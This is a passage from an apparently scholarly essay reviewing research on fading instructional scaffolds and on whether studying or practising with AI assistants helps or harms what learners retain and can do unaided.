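If *p* is 0.4, *s* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.2, a correct answer raises *p* to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75. The program then adds a little to *p* for what she learned by practising, and hides a step once *p* is high enough.

This works only while *c* is low. If the student can get answers from a classmate or a chatbot, she may be right nearly every time without having the skill. With *c* at 0.9, the same correct answer is no evidence of mastery, so *p* stays at 0.4. A program that still has *c* set to 0.2 will raise its estimate to 0.75 and may withdraw help that she needs.

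The third possibility is to let learners choose when to get help, usually with a button that hides or reveals it. The program then doesn't have to measure anything, but learners have to judge their own competence, which novices often do badly. Koedinger and Aleven, who studied tutoring programs with hint buttons, described students who kept pressing the button until the program gave them the answer. A researcher with a general-purpose AI assistant usually has to make the same judgement, since nobody else decides when she consults it.

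### How much help, and for whom

Even an accurate diagnosis leaves open how much help to give. With too much, the student never practises the difficult part, and with too little she gets stuck or practises her mistakes. Koedinger and Aleven called this the assistance dilemma. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* connects it to the long debate between direct instruction and discovery learning, and argues that resolving it would require finding the best level of each kind of help for a particular goal and state of knowledge, rather than deciding which side is right. That seems correct, but it makes the dilemma more a research programme than a theory, because it predicts nothing about a new tool until somebody has measured those levels.

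Some old evidence suggests that too much help hinders learning. VanLehn (2007) recounts a 1975 study in which Wood and Middleton watched young children learn to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole solution and asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". But the study belongs to the same line of puzzle research as the 1978 experiment that failed to replicate in 2025, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

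The best level of help also changes as people learn, because help that serves novices hinders more advanced learners (the *expertise reversal effect*). The usual explanation, from cognitive load theory, is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A novice without worked steps uses up that capacity searching for a way forward. An advanced student already has a method, so worked steps give her more to read and reconcile with it. If this explanation is right, fading gives students practice on their own and saves them from reading instructions they no longer need.

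Reisslein, Sullivan and Reisslein (2007) varied the speed of backward fading for learners with different amounts of prior knowledge. Those who knew least did best when the steps were removed slowly, while those who knew most did better with fast fading than with slow, so no single speed suited everyone. Software that adapts to the student can still have this problem. *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Tithi and Alam, 2026) compared two adaptive methods. Bayesian knowledge tracing produced the largest improvement among students with little prior knowledge. Deep reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error what to offer, produced higher final scores among students who already knew a lot.

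These differences don't always appear. Among 245 biology students aged 13 to 16, faded worked examples neither improved nor harmed how well students learned and retained science content. The expertise reversal effect is a good reason to expect that one policy won't suit everyone, but teachers can't use it to determine the point at which help starts to hinder a particular class.

### Fading prompts in a chemistry unit

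The clearest classroom evidence for fading comes from *Supporting Students' Construction of Scientific Explanations by Fading Scaffolds in Instructional Materials* (McNeill, Lizotte and colleagues, 2006). In an eight-week chemistry unit, 331 seventh-graders learned to write explanations made up of a claim, evidence for it, and reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. One group had detailed written prompts for every investigation, and the other had prompts that became shorter over time.

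The Israeli Ministry of Education's *מתן תמיכה לתלמידים בהבניית הסברים מדעיים באמצעות פיגומים מתפוגגים בחומרי הוראה* (2017), a Hebrew summary of the experiment for teachers, reproduces the prompts. In one task, the first-stage prompts asked both groups to state whether a nail and a wrench were the same substance, give two pieces of evidence, and write a sentence connecting the evidence to the claim. At the second stage, the faded prompts no longer mentioned the nail, the wrench or the number of pieces of evidence. By the third stage, they had shrunk to one line reminding students to include a claim, evidence and reasoning, while the other group still had the full version.

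Both groups improved on all three components. The faded group gave stronger reasoning on test questions without prompts. Fading had shown no significant advantage in the students' classwork during the unit, so measuring only classwork would have missed the benefit.

McNeill and colleagues attribute the result to reasoning being the hardest of the three components. On their account, as the prompts disappeared, students had to work out again for themselves what the reasoning required, which made the task harder in the short run but left them more independent. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test the mechanism directly. McNeill and colleagues also suspected that students had misunderstood the word "connect" in the reasoning prompt. The continuous group saw that prompt until the end of the unit, while the faded group eventually stopped seeing it. Some of the advantage might have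 come from removing a confusing prompt, in which case a better-worded permanent prompt would have done as well.

The prompts taught students the form of an explanation, while the rest of the unit taught the chemistry. In Perkins's terms, they supported higher-order knowledge. Students who knew more of the content also wrote better explanations, as one would expect, since somebody who doesn't know which properties identify a substance can't say why her evidence matters, even if she remembers the three headings. So the experiment is good evidence about fading support for a way of working, but much weaker evidence about fading a supply of facts.

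Another comparison, *The value of fixed versus faded self‑regulatory scaffolds*, looked at whether the benefit lasts. In it, 134 fourth-graders solved mathematics problems with questions that prompted them to plan, monitor and reflect on their work. One group kept all the questions, while the other gradually lost them. The researchers tested the children at the end of the programme and again three months later. The results favoured the faded group, particularly in metacognition, the awareness and control of one's own thinking. Because this was a quasi-experiment, without full random assignment, the groups may have differed from the start.

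### Why the meta-analyses seem to disagree

Within four years, Brian Belland and several collaborators published three analyses that pooled experiments on computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Each analysis had a different finding about fading.

*A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2014) covered 97 outcomes from 35 studies. On average, students with scaffolding scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than those without it. Scaffolds that adjusted to performance had significantly larger effects than scaffolds that faded on a fixed schedule. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* (2015) reported an average effect of 0.53. In the 2015 analysis, scaffolds that never faded did better than scaffolds that faded on a schedule, and whether scaffolds faded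 explained 30% of the variability in outcomes.

The largest analysis, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), covered 333 outcomes from 144 studies. The average effect was 0.46 standard deviations, which would lift a student from the middle of the unsupported group to about its 68th percentile. Neither changing the support over time nor the rule governing the change made a detectable difference.

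The two smaller analyses don't contradict each other. Both count against fixed schedules, and the pilot's result about scheduled fading is not evidence against fading that follows the student's performance. The 2014 analysis is also not independent of the 2017 one. It was an early report from a project that expected to code about 150 studies, so the advantage of adaptive support may have been a chance pattern in the first 97 outcomes that disappeared as more were added.

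But the 2017 result is weak evidence that fading doesn't matter, because so few of the programs faded. Of the 333 outcomes, 216 came from scaffolds that never changed, 62 from scaffolds that only added help, 43 from scaffolds that both added and removed it, and just 12 from scaffolds that only removed it. If outcomes within each group had a standard deviation of 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration, the difference between the average of the 12 and the average of the 216 would have a standard error of about 0.15. Fading would then have to change the effect by about 0.29, more than half of the total benefit of scaffolding, to reach statistical significance. The analysis could therefore easily have missed an effect large enough to interest teachers.

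The comparison is also indirect, because each study compared a scaffold with a control group, and the meta-analysis then compared the studies that used fading with those that didn't. These studies differed in students, subjects and tests. Designers might have chosen fading for harder skills, which would make fading look less effective than it is. McNeill and colleagues avoided this by testing both kinds of prompt on students taking the same unit. The meta-analysis also counted a tutoring program as performance-based even if students could press a hint button whenever they liked, which mixes two rules in one category.

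The main comparisons in these analyses also don't separate tests students took alone from tests they took with the scaffold still available. In the chemistry experiment, the benefit of fading appeared only on the questions without prompts. If students had the scaffold for many of the pooled tests, those results would have diluted any similar benefit in the other studies.

The average effect still shows that a scaffold can improve test results without fading, since about 65% of the outcomes came from unchanging support. Pea's definition would exclude most of these programs, but the students who used them did better than those who didn't. The 2017 analysis also found the largest effects among adults, which is somewhat encouraging for research tools. However, the pilot analysis found smaller effects in studies with no threats to internal validity than in studies with two, so better experiments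 may show a benefit below the average.

### Removing help without handing over responsibility

Fading could also fail even at the right speed. In *Distributed Cognition as a Lens to Understand the Effects of Scaffolds* (2011), Belland argues that scaffolding ultimately aims to transfer responsibility to the learner, and that fading alone doesn't achieve this. Like Pea and Perkins, he treats the learner and the support as one system. Within that system, somebody has to do the executive work of deciding what to do next and whether the last step succeeded.

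If a program chooses the owl student's variables for five weeks and then stops, she will have had no practice in choosing them herself. If she had always chosen the variables and the program had only looked up lifespans, she would have been responsible for the investigation from the beginning, and it might matter little whether the lookup was ever withdrawn. On this view, a teacher who wants a student to become independent should look at which decisions the student makes while she still has help.

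In the study of the science journals, one teacher adapted help to what students needed as the journals became less structured. The other mostly continued the static kind of help the journals had provided, and his students' performance fell significantly over time. Two teachers differ in many ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. But it shows that students can get worse as written support fades, and the result may depend on whether other help in the classroom adapts to them.

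### Full, adaptive and on-demand help in college algebra

Reddig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Static, Dynamic, or Adaptive?*, compared different rules with adults, in conditions closer to those of a working researcher. They studied Apprentice Tutors, an optional algebra program, at a technical college in Georgia during the 2024–25 school year. The program served nine sections of a course, all with the same instructor. When students first opened the program, it randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

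- *Full scaffolding* displayed every step of a problem, and students had to complete them all.
- *Adaptive scaffolding* hid steps as the program's estimate of the student's mastery rose. At 25% mastery it displayed the first 75% of the steps, and at 75% mastery the first 25%. Students could bring steps back.
- *On-demand scaffolding* displayed only a box for the final answer, with a button that revealed the steps one by one.

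Reddig and colleagues report that 110 students took part, although their three group sizes add up to 109. Another 276 students in the same classes never used the program. Average course grades were 65% with full scaffolding, 76% with adaptive scaffolding and 79% with on-demand scaffolding. After adjusting for differences between sections, the on-demand group was 9.8 points ahead of the full-scaffolding group (p = 0.018). The adaptive group's 7.6-point lead over the full-scaffolding group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

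These grades are useful evidence about unaided performance because the course assessments didn't break problems into steps as the full version did. But the most successful version never withdrew help. It began with almost no visible help and let students ask for more, while the version that faded help came second. The result favours giving adults control over the help, at least in a voluntary program, but is weak evidence about gradual withdrawal. It also conflicts with the worry that learners can't judge what they need, though these students were mostly revising school material, so they probably had some idea of what they had forgotten.

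Part of the explanation may be that the full version discouraged students, who had previously described its many steps as overwhelming. The on-demand group completed about 239 more problems than the full-scaffolding group, and Reddig and colleagues conclude that this extra practice was the main reason for the on-demand group's better grades. However, they estimate that it accounts for only about 28% of the advantage, with a confidence interval from −1% to 137%, so it might explain nearly all of the advantage or none of it.

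The interfaces themselves also account for some of the difference during practice. A factoring problem had between 10 and 20 boxes in the full version and could have only one in the on-demand version. A problem with one box takes less work to finish and gives students fewer chances to make a mistake. A student who fills in each box correctly 95% of the time would complete a 15-box problem without an error only 46% of the time. The lower error rates in the adaptive and on-demand groups are therefore hard to interpret as evidence of learning.

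A better adaptive version is probably possible. The one tested looked exactly like the full version at the start, so it could put people off in the same way. It also used one average estimate for the whole problem and always hid the last steps first, so a student who had mastered the beginning of a problem but not the end would keep seeing steps she didn't need and lose the ones she did. Reddig and colleagues suggest assuming at first that the student knows the material and adding steps when she struggles.

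### Predictions about withdrawing AI help

This research does not support the prediction that taking an AI assistant away on a schedule, such as one day a week, will make researchers more independent. Fixed schedules have the weakest record in the smaller meta-analyses, and the best result in their favour comes from twelve- and thirteen-year-olds who lost written prompts. A student can replace a prompt by remembering one line, but a researcher who loses an assistant that wrote her simulation has to replace the process that produced it, which she may never have seen. Experiments that compare AI tutors restricted to hints with tutors free to give answers provide more direct evidence about that difference.

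The research also gives little support to the claim that an assistant necessarily prevents learning if its support never fades. Most of the scaffolds in the largest meta-analysis never faded, and their users still learned more than the control groups. If AI assistants do harm competence, what they do for the user is a more likely cause than how long they keep doing it.

Withdrawing help at the same rate for everyone will probably suit some researchers and hurt others, with newcomers to a field the most likely to get stuck. An organisation that monitors only the quality of assisted work may not notice whether its staff are becoming more or less capable, just as the chemistry students' classwork did not show how they would do on the test. Fading based on performance has the same problem. An estimate of a researcher's skill can't be used to decide when to withdraw help if it is based on answers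 the assistant supplied, so at least some of the evidence would have to come from work she does without the assistant.

Studies of generative AI are beginning to use the language of scaffolding, but they often measure something other than fading. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, a nine-week study of second-language writers, distinguishes fading from maintenance, which is what learners can sustain once support is unavailable. It compared two kinds of coaching and tested the learners afterwards, but did not vary how quickly the coaching was withdrawn. Such a test can show that a skill lasts after the AI that helped to teach it is gone, which is what the argument about AI assistants needs. To show that fading helped, researchers would have to repeat the design of the chemistry experiment by reducing the AI help for one group, leaving it unchanged for another until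 the same last day, and then giving both groups the same task without it.

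## Supplying knowledge and supplying the answer

The optimist's argument for AI assistants also assumes that people learn the knowledge a tool gives them. VERA's evaluations tested biology and modelling in general, not whether students remembered the values the encyclopedia had filled in. Experiments with general-purpose assistants test this assumption more directly, since many of them test people on related material after taking the assistant away. Some of these experiments found that people learned more with AI, and others found that they learned much less.

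### Four things an assistant can supply

Suppose the owl student asks an AI assistant for help with her model. It could supply:

- *Facts*: barn owls eat mostly voles, and voles live in rough grassland.
- *Explanations*: mowing removes the voles' cover, so hungry owls raise fewer young even though no mower ever touches an owl.
- *Candidate formulations*: two or three versions of her hypothesis or diagram, which she can choose between and edit.
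- *Finished work*: the completed model, with a paragraph interpreting its curve.

These leave her with different amounts to do. If she gets only the facts, she has to work out where voles belong in the model. An explanation gives her some of that reasoning, but she still has to apply it to her own diagram. With candidate formulations, she has to judge between versions but doesn't have to think of them, and with finished work, she only has to accept or reject it.

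Whether a reply supplies knowledge or just the finished answer depends on what the person is meant to learn. A pupil who types 5/6 − 1/3 into a chatbot and gets back 1/2 has learned nothing about subtracting fractions, because the reply doesn't include the method. But a student who asks what carbon capture is gets material that a test on the topic would cover. This makes the experiments harder to compare than they look.

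### Why some kinds of help might leave less behind

Cognitive load theory, the usual explanation for why worked steps help novices, gives a reason for an assistant to supply quite a lot of information. A student who spends twenty minutes hunting for a vole's lifespan has less attention left for working out how it affects the population. The assistant can look it up without taking away anything she was meant to practise. But the freed attention helps her only if she uses it for the rest of the task, which she can't do if the assistant also builds and interprets the model.

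The *generation effect* is a reason to supply less. People usually remember material better if they produced it than if they read it. Someone who fills in the gap in "owl, v_le" will tend to remember the pair better than someone who saw "owl, vole" in full. When an assistant offers candidate formulations, the user no longer has to produce the wording, and when it supplies finished work, the user produces almost nothing.

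Research on tutoring has related findings. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain things to themselves moderately improved their learning. It also describes a distinction between instrumental help-seeking, where a learner asks for just enough help to continue, and executive help-seeking, where she asks someone to do the next step for her. Learners who seek executive help tend to learn less.

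The owl student can't generate a fact she has never met, so the two theories together support giving her the facts she couldn't derive and letting her make the inferences she can. They are less clear about explanations, which raise the assistance dilemma again because they reduce the load on a novice but also replace the explanation she might have built herself.

### Learning an unfamiliar topic

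*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can retain what they learn with an AI assistant. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay about it. Half, chosen at random, could use AI, nearly always ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The others could still use Google, Wikipedia and the library website, so both groups could easily look up facts. Everyone then answered five questions without help. About a week later, they answered ten new questions and wrote another essay, again without help.

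On the first test, the students with AI access scored an average of 6.7 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. This gain of 0.27 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about its 61st percentile. On a longer test a week later, the advantage was 5.1 points. This was still 0.27 standard deviations because scores on the longer test varied less.

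The gain is modest, at a third of a question on the first test and half a question on the second, a week later. Some of the first gain may also have come from cheating. Students who had been allowed AI while studying were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules of the first test, and the researchers estimate that this could account for up to about a third of the effect. Still, the second result is evidence that ordinary access to a chatbot can help students gain knowledge they retain.

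Contractor and Reyes also had a language model sort the students' chat logs. Of the students who used AI, 49% only had it work with them, mostly by explaining concepts, while 32% only had it do the work, mostly by drafting text. Having text drafted raised the quality of the first essay by 0.54 standard deviations, but the advantage a week later was 0.02, so these students' better essays didn't reflect better writing ability. For students who sought explanations, the advantage was 0.05 on the first essay and 0.22 a week later, though neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

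The contrast is much weaker on the knowledge test. A week later, the explanation-seekers were 0.29 standard deviations ahead of students without AI, and the text-drafters were 0.19 ahead. The standard errors are 0.15 and 0.19, so a gap of 0.10 could easily be chance. The drafters may have learned some facts from the text they were handing in, since an essay on carbon capture has to include some explanation of how it works. Students also chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted an essay written for them may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

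Contractor and Reyes compared their results with those of 13 randomised experiments that gave people AI during a learning task and then tested them without it. The pooled effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains often from systems designed to coach. But the Middlebury students had an unrestricted chatbot and still gained, so having finished work available doesn't by itself prevent learning.

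### A delay that didn't help

If immediate answers are the problem, making people think first should help solve it. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a simple version of this idea with 334 university students in Berlin. The students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook before a 25-question test. One group had only the text, a second could also question a GPT-4-based tutor from the start, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone.

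Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that the delay would improve scores. Instead, students with unrestricted access did best, scoring 0.34 standard deviations above the text-only group. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 above that group, which was not statistically significant. The 0.21 difference between the two AI groups falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.066), so it isn't strong evidence that waiting does harm, but the results do count against the assumption that delaying help must improve scores.

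Students with unrestricted access still read the textbook, for nearly six minutes on average before asking anything, and then asked more questions as the session went on. The students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues suggest that these students' confusions had been piling up, while the others could clear up each difficulty as they met it.

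The delay limited when students could get help but not what kind, so the experiment provides little evidence about an assistant that answers questions at any time but declines to write the essay. The students also had no work to outsource, because their only task was to read and then take a test. Those with unrestricted access put a somewhat smaller share of their questions into understanding concepts, and a larger share into summaries and other memory aids. These differences were only marginally significant, but they don't suggest that more conceptual questions produced the higher scores.

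### Practising with the answers available

The best-known evidence of harm is an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, with about 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* that unrestricted access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice raised scores on the practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. Other pupils used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. According to Fischer and colleagues, the harm disappeared in that group, while Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, describe it as only partly reduced. On either account, pupils given hints later did better alone than pupils given answers, but did not clearly do better than pupils who had practised without AI.

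Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first two, people worked through fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading-comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance test. People could skip any question.

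| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided: AI group | Solved unaided: control | Skipped unaided: AI group | Skipped unaided: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, which left more weak students in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions before the AI was available. The gap in unaided scores was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping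 was no longer statistically significant.

A loss of 6 points after a quarter of an hour is still worrying. Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people gave up more often. People used to getting answers in seconds may find ordinary effort slow by comparison, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that the control group had just practised 11 fraction problems, while many people in the AI group had asked the AI for the answers. The experiments can't show how long the harm lasts, because the unaided test came immediately afterwards.

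In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, almost the same as the control group. The kind of help may explain this difference, but people chose which kind to ask for, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

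The results for the remaining 12% suggest how much that choice could distort the comparison. These 37 people had the assistant but said they hadn't used it, and they solved 89% of the final problems. The control group, which also worked without AI, solved 77%. Having an assistant and not using it doesn't teach fractions, so the 12-point difference probably reflects the sort of people who didn't use it, along with some luck in a small group. This difference is slightly larger than the 11-point difference between people who took hints and people who took answers. The groups had scored similarly on the pretest, but its three easy questions couldn't measure determination.

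### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

Short experiments can't show what happens when teenagers use AI for months without supervision. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used up to 30 months of school records to study 26,811 pupils, aged roughly 12 to 18, in one county in central China. By June 2025, around 80% of them were using AI. Six months after a pupil started using it, homework scores had risen by 18% and the time spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

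Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, so the researchers used a *difference-in-differences* design. They took the change in scores among pupils who started using AI and subtracted the change over the same months among pupils who never did. With scores rescaled so that the average without AI is 100, the adopters fell from about 100 to 80 while the others stayed near 100. The estimated effect is (80 − 100) − (100 − 100), or −20. If harder exams had lowered the non-users' average to 95, the estimate would have been −15. Strömberg and colleagues repeated this calculation for each month's new adopters and averaged the results.

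The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as ability or family income. It assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without AI the adopters' scores would have changed by the same amount as everyone else's. The two groups' scores did move together before adoption, and their averages were nearly identical. This supports the assumption, but it can't rule out that something else in a pupil's life changed in the same month they adopted AI.

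A pupil who loses interest in school, for example, might start using AI to get homework out of the way and also stop revising. In this design, both changes would look like effects of AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that if such collapses were common, they would also appear among pupils who weren't using AI. Only five of those pupils had a drop as large as 20% over six months. This is a good reply, especially for the early months when few pupils had access, but it is weaker if most disengaged pupils quickly become AI users.

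The starting dates are another weak point, because pupils reported them from memory in a June 2025 survey. Teachers told them to check when they had registered their accounts, but nobody knows how many did. Falling standards could also have affected the comparison group, for instance if teachers wrote easier exams for classes with many AI users. The researchers found similar losses on exams shared across the county, and no sign that non-users did worse in classes with more AI users. They also found losses of 24% and 18% after two years on high-school and college entrance exams, but these results rest on weaker comparisons because each pupil took those exams only once or twice.

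The direction of the result is more credible than its size. A 20% fall amounts to 1.4 standard deviations, which would take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging a pupil's marks across seven or nine subjects makes the standard deviation unusually small, and that the Turkish trial found a similar loss in percentage terms. But in mathematics alone their estimate is 0.84 standard deviations, more than four times the 0.19 that Contractor and Reyes give for the Turkish pupils. The lost homework time was also only 5% or 6% of the pupils' weekly study time, though homework may be unusually valuable because it makes pupils retrieve what they know, and pupils who outsource it may follow later lessons less well.

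Strömberg and colleagues didn't see what pupils asked their chatbots, so they inferred it from how long homework took. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework in less than 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone without AI. They got high homework marks and very low exam marks, as one would expect if they were copying. AI users who spent between 50 and 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time, and their exam scores before AI had been ordinary. This fits the idea that AI harms learning by replacing the work. But these slower pupils may have had stricter parents, and making the others spend longer on homework wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

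Rismanchian and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by comparing types of problem instead of types of student. They used records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform where students can paste word problems into a chatbot but have to solve graph problems by manipulating the graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. Response times in supervised placement tests showed no such change.

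The odds of a correct answer to a word problem in a proctored test also fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students had previously got an item right, about 64% would do so afterwards. In tests without a proctor, the relative odds rose by 85%. A general loss of interest in mathematics would have affected both types of problem, so it can't easily explain this pattern. The 25% estimate comes from only 6,698 answers and is compatible with a fall of anywhere between 2% and 44%. The study also doesn't identify which students used AI. The results support the conclusion that outsourced practice teaches less, but suggest a much smaller loss than the Chinese study does.

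### Comparing kinds of help directly

The experiments used different assistants and different tasks, so a gain in one and a loss in another might reflect the quality of the advice. Li and colleagues controlled for this by always giving the assistant the best next move in a board game. In the larger part of their work, 111 adults played an Othello endgame with help from GPT-5.5 and then two similar endgames without it. Another 100 people played all three alone.

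People who often asked for the best move did better while they had the assistant (a correlation of 0.38) and worse afterwards (−0.22). Those who often wrote out their own thinking did no better with the assistant but did better without it (0.36). When the assistant named the best move, this correlated with worse later play (−0.24). When it described the position, for example by listing the legal moves, this correlated with better play (0.23). Li and colleagues define such descriptions as not evaluating the position, so here they count as facts rather than explanations.

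We would expect this pattern if people learn more from facts than from answers. But people chose what to type, and someone who enjoys analysing a board will probably both think aloud and play well later. Li and colleagues adjusted for the quality of people's first move and their self-rated skill, which don't fully capture that kind of interest. They also rewrote real messages and sent them to the assistant again. Turning a request into a question about the previous move produced more descriptions of the board. This shows that users can change the help they get by asking differently, but not that the different help would have taught them more.

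People who had used AI afterwards played better than people who had never had it by an average of 0.25 discs out of 64, which is no real difference. An assistant that would name the best move whenever asked therefore did no detectable harm overall.

Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, isolated the effect of candidate formulations more cleanly by controlling which help people got. They asked 20 graduate students in computing to write mathematics problems based on everyday scenes, such as nine friends shaking hands at a party, and then to revise each problem after feedback from GPT-4o. In one session GPT-4o gave two guiding questions about the draft, and in the other it gave two reworded versions. The scenes and session order varied between students so that neither would favour one kind of feedback.

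The reworded versions improved the problems by 1.95 points on a quality scale from 0 to 8, and the questions improved them by 0.72. The reworded versions had the clearest advantage in clarity and novelty, the qualities a student could copy from a rewording. Revision took about twice as long with questions. One participant found the reworded versions "easier to act on" but said the questions "made me think more".

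There was no later test without AI, so the experiment measures only assisted performance. The longer revision time may reflect useful thinking, or students may have been stuck. The first drafts are weak evidence about learning, since students wrote them without help and wrote two of the three in each session after seeing some feedback. Their average quality was 2.13 in the sessions with rewordings and 2.00 in the sessions with questions. If either kind of feedback had quickly made students much better at writing problems, those averages would probably have been further apart. The experiment does show that an assistant that supplies wordings will look better than one that asks questions to anyone who judges it by the quality of the immediate result.

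### What explains the conflicting results?

Differences in what the assistant supplies explain some of the conflict. The strongest evidence is the Turkish trial, which assigned pupils either hints or full access and then tested them alone. The comparisons at Middlebury, in the fraction experiments and in the board games point the same way, but people sorted themselves into groups in all of them. More studies of that kind won't help much, since the same sort of person may ask for explanations in each one.

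The task probably matters just as much. The clear gains came when people learned about a topic and then answered questions on it, so the assistant's replies contained the material being tested. Most of the losses came when people practised a procedure and the replies contained only its results. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers learned less about a new programming library when they used AI, and that task also involves a skill as well as facts. The Chinese results don't fit this division neatly, because the losses were largest in politics and geography, which presumably involve a lot of factual knowledge. Perhaps pupils who copy an answer without reading it don't pick up facts either.

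Differences in incentives could produce much the same pattern. Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct answers and kept them in the room for at least 50 minutes, so they gained little by rushing. Fischer and colleagues paid for each correct answer and fixed the study time. Liu and colleagues told people they would be paid the same however many problems they solved. The Chinese pupils had strong reasons to do well in exams, but on any evening they could finish their homework early and do something else.

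This makes learning per minute a poor guide to learning overall. Suppose an assistant helps someone learn 20% more per minute, but she spends 30% less time on the subject because the work is done sooner. She learns 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times as much as she would have without it. Contractor and Reyes caution that their result holds study time fixed and doesn't imply that wider use of AI would raise learning.

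People therefore learn the knowledge a tool supplies under some conditions. Adults can retain information about a new topic for at least a week after studying it with AI, if they have time to read and some reason to remember. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody matched the test questions to what the assistant had told each student. There is little evidence that people learn when the tool supplies only the results of a skill.

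A researcher who uses an assistant to look up a fact about voles falls between these cases. The reply contains the fact, so she could learn it. But she is usually trying to finish an analysis, not prepare for a test, and she has plenty of other uses for the time she saves. Her incentives are closer to those of the pupils doing their homework than to those of the undergraduates at Middlebury.

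## The capacity to judge a model's output

The optimist's next premise is that people who learn from a tool also learn to judge a model's output. Most experiments on learning with AI don't test this, because participants answer questions, and answering a question about carbon capture is different from noticing that somebody else's answer is wrong.

The capacity to judge a model's output has at least five parts. A person has to know the domain, such as how hunger affects an owl's brood. She has to know that a model is an abstraction, so its output follows from assumptions that may be false. She also has to find errors, fix them without adding new ones, and know how confident to be in the result.

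People can have some parts of this capacity without the others. A gamekeeper may know owls better than most ecologists without ever having seen a simulation, and a statistician who knows little about owls can see why the two owl models give the same curve. The students who used VERA improved slightly at biology but not at questions about modelling, and some seemed to treat its simulations as "ground truths". Evidence that a tool improves one part of the capacity therefore doesn't show that it improves the rest.

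Lin and Sohail divide the capacity differently, according to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), an article on AI-supported scholarship. They propose three "meta-skills": strategic direction, critical discernment and systematic calibration. The last two correspond roughly to finding errors and knowing how sure to be.

### An animal with 103 young

Take an imaginary mammal, with invented values. It lives for 120 months, has its first young at 18 months and has one more every 12 months after that. If *L* is its lifespan, *m* its age at first birth and *i* the interval between births, the most young it can have is

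(*L* − *m*) ÷ *i*, rounded down, plus 1

Dividing 102 by 12 gives 8.5, which rounds down to 8, and adding the first birth makes nine. If the source gives the interval as 1 year and somebody types 1 into a box that expects months, the model allows 102 ÷ 1 + 1 = 103 young.

Someone who knows the species would see at once that 103 is absurd, but someone who doesn't can still find the error by checking for consistency. If she remembers that she meant one birth a year, she can work out that ten years is too short for 103 births. That check takes only arithmetic and the habit of asking whether an output fits what she meant to put in.

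Either check requires her to see the lifetime number of young. A program like VERA plots populations over time, so the mistake would appear as a steeply rising curve, which a species without predators would also produce. She would have to think of calculating the number, and nothing on the screen would prompt her to.

A table of facts might not help. If it lists the interval as "1 year", she may see a 1 in both the table and the model and conclude that they match. If it lists "12 months", she will notice the mismatch, but only if she looks at that row. The table is most useful to someone who already suspects the birth rate. Software that converted the units would help more, because it would prevent the error without relying on anyone's judgment.

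Finding the error doesn't guarantee a good repair. If she notices only that 103 is too high, she might shorten the lifespan until the total looks right. With a lifespan of 26 months, the model gives nine young again, one a month from month 18 to month 26. The total is now correct, but two of the inputs are wrong, so the simulated animals will breed far too often and die far too young.

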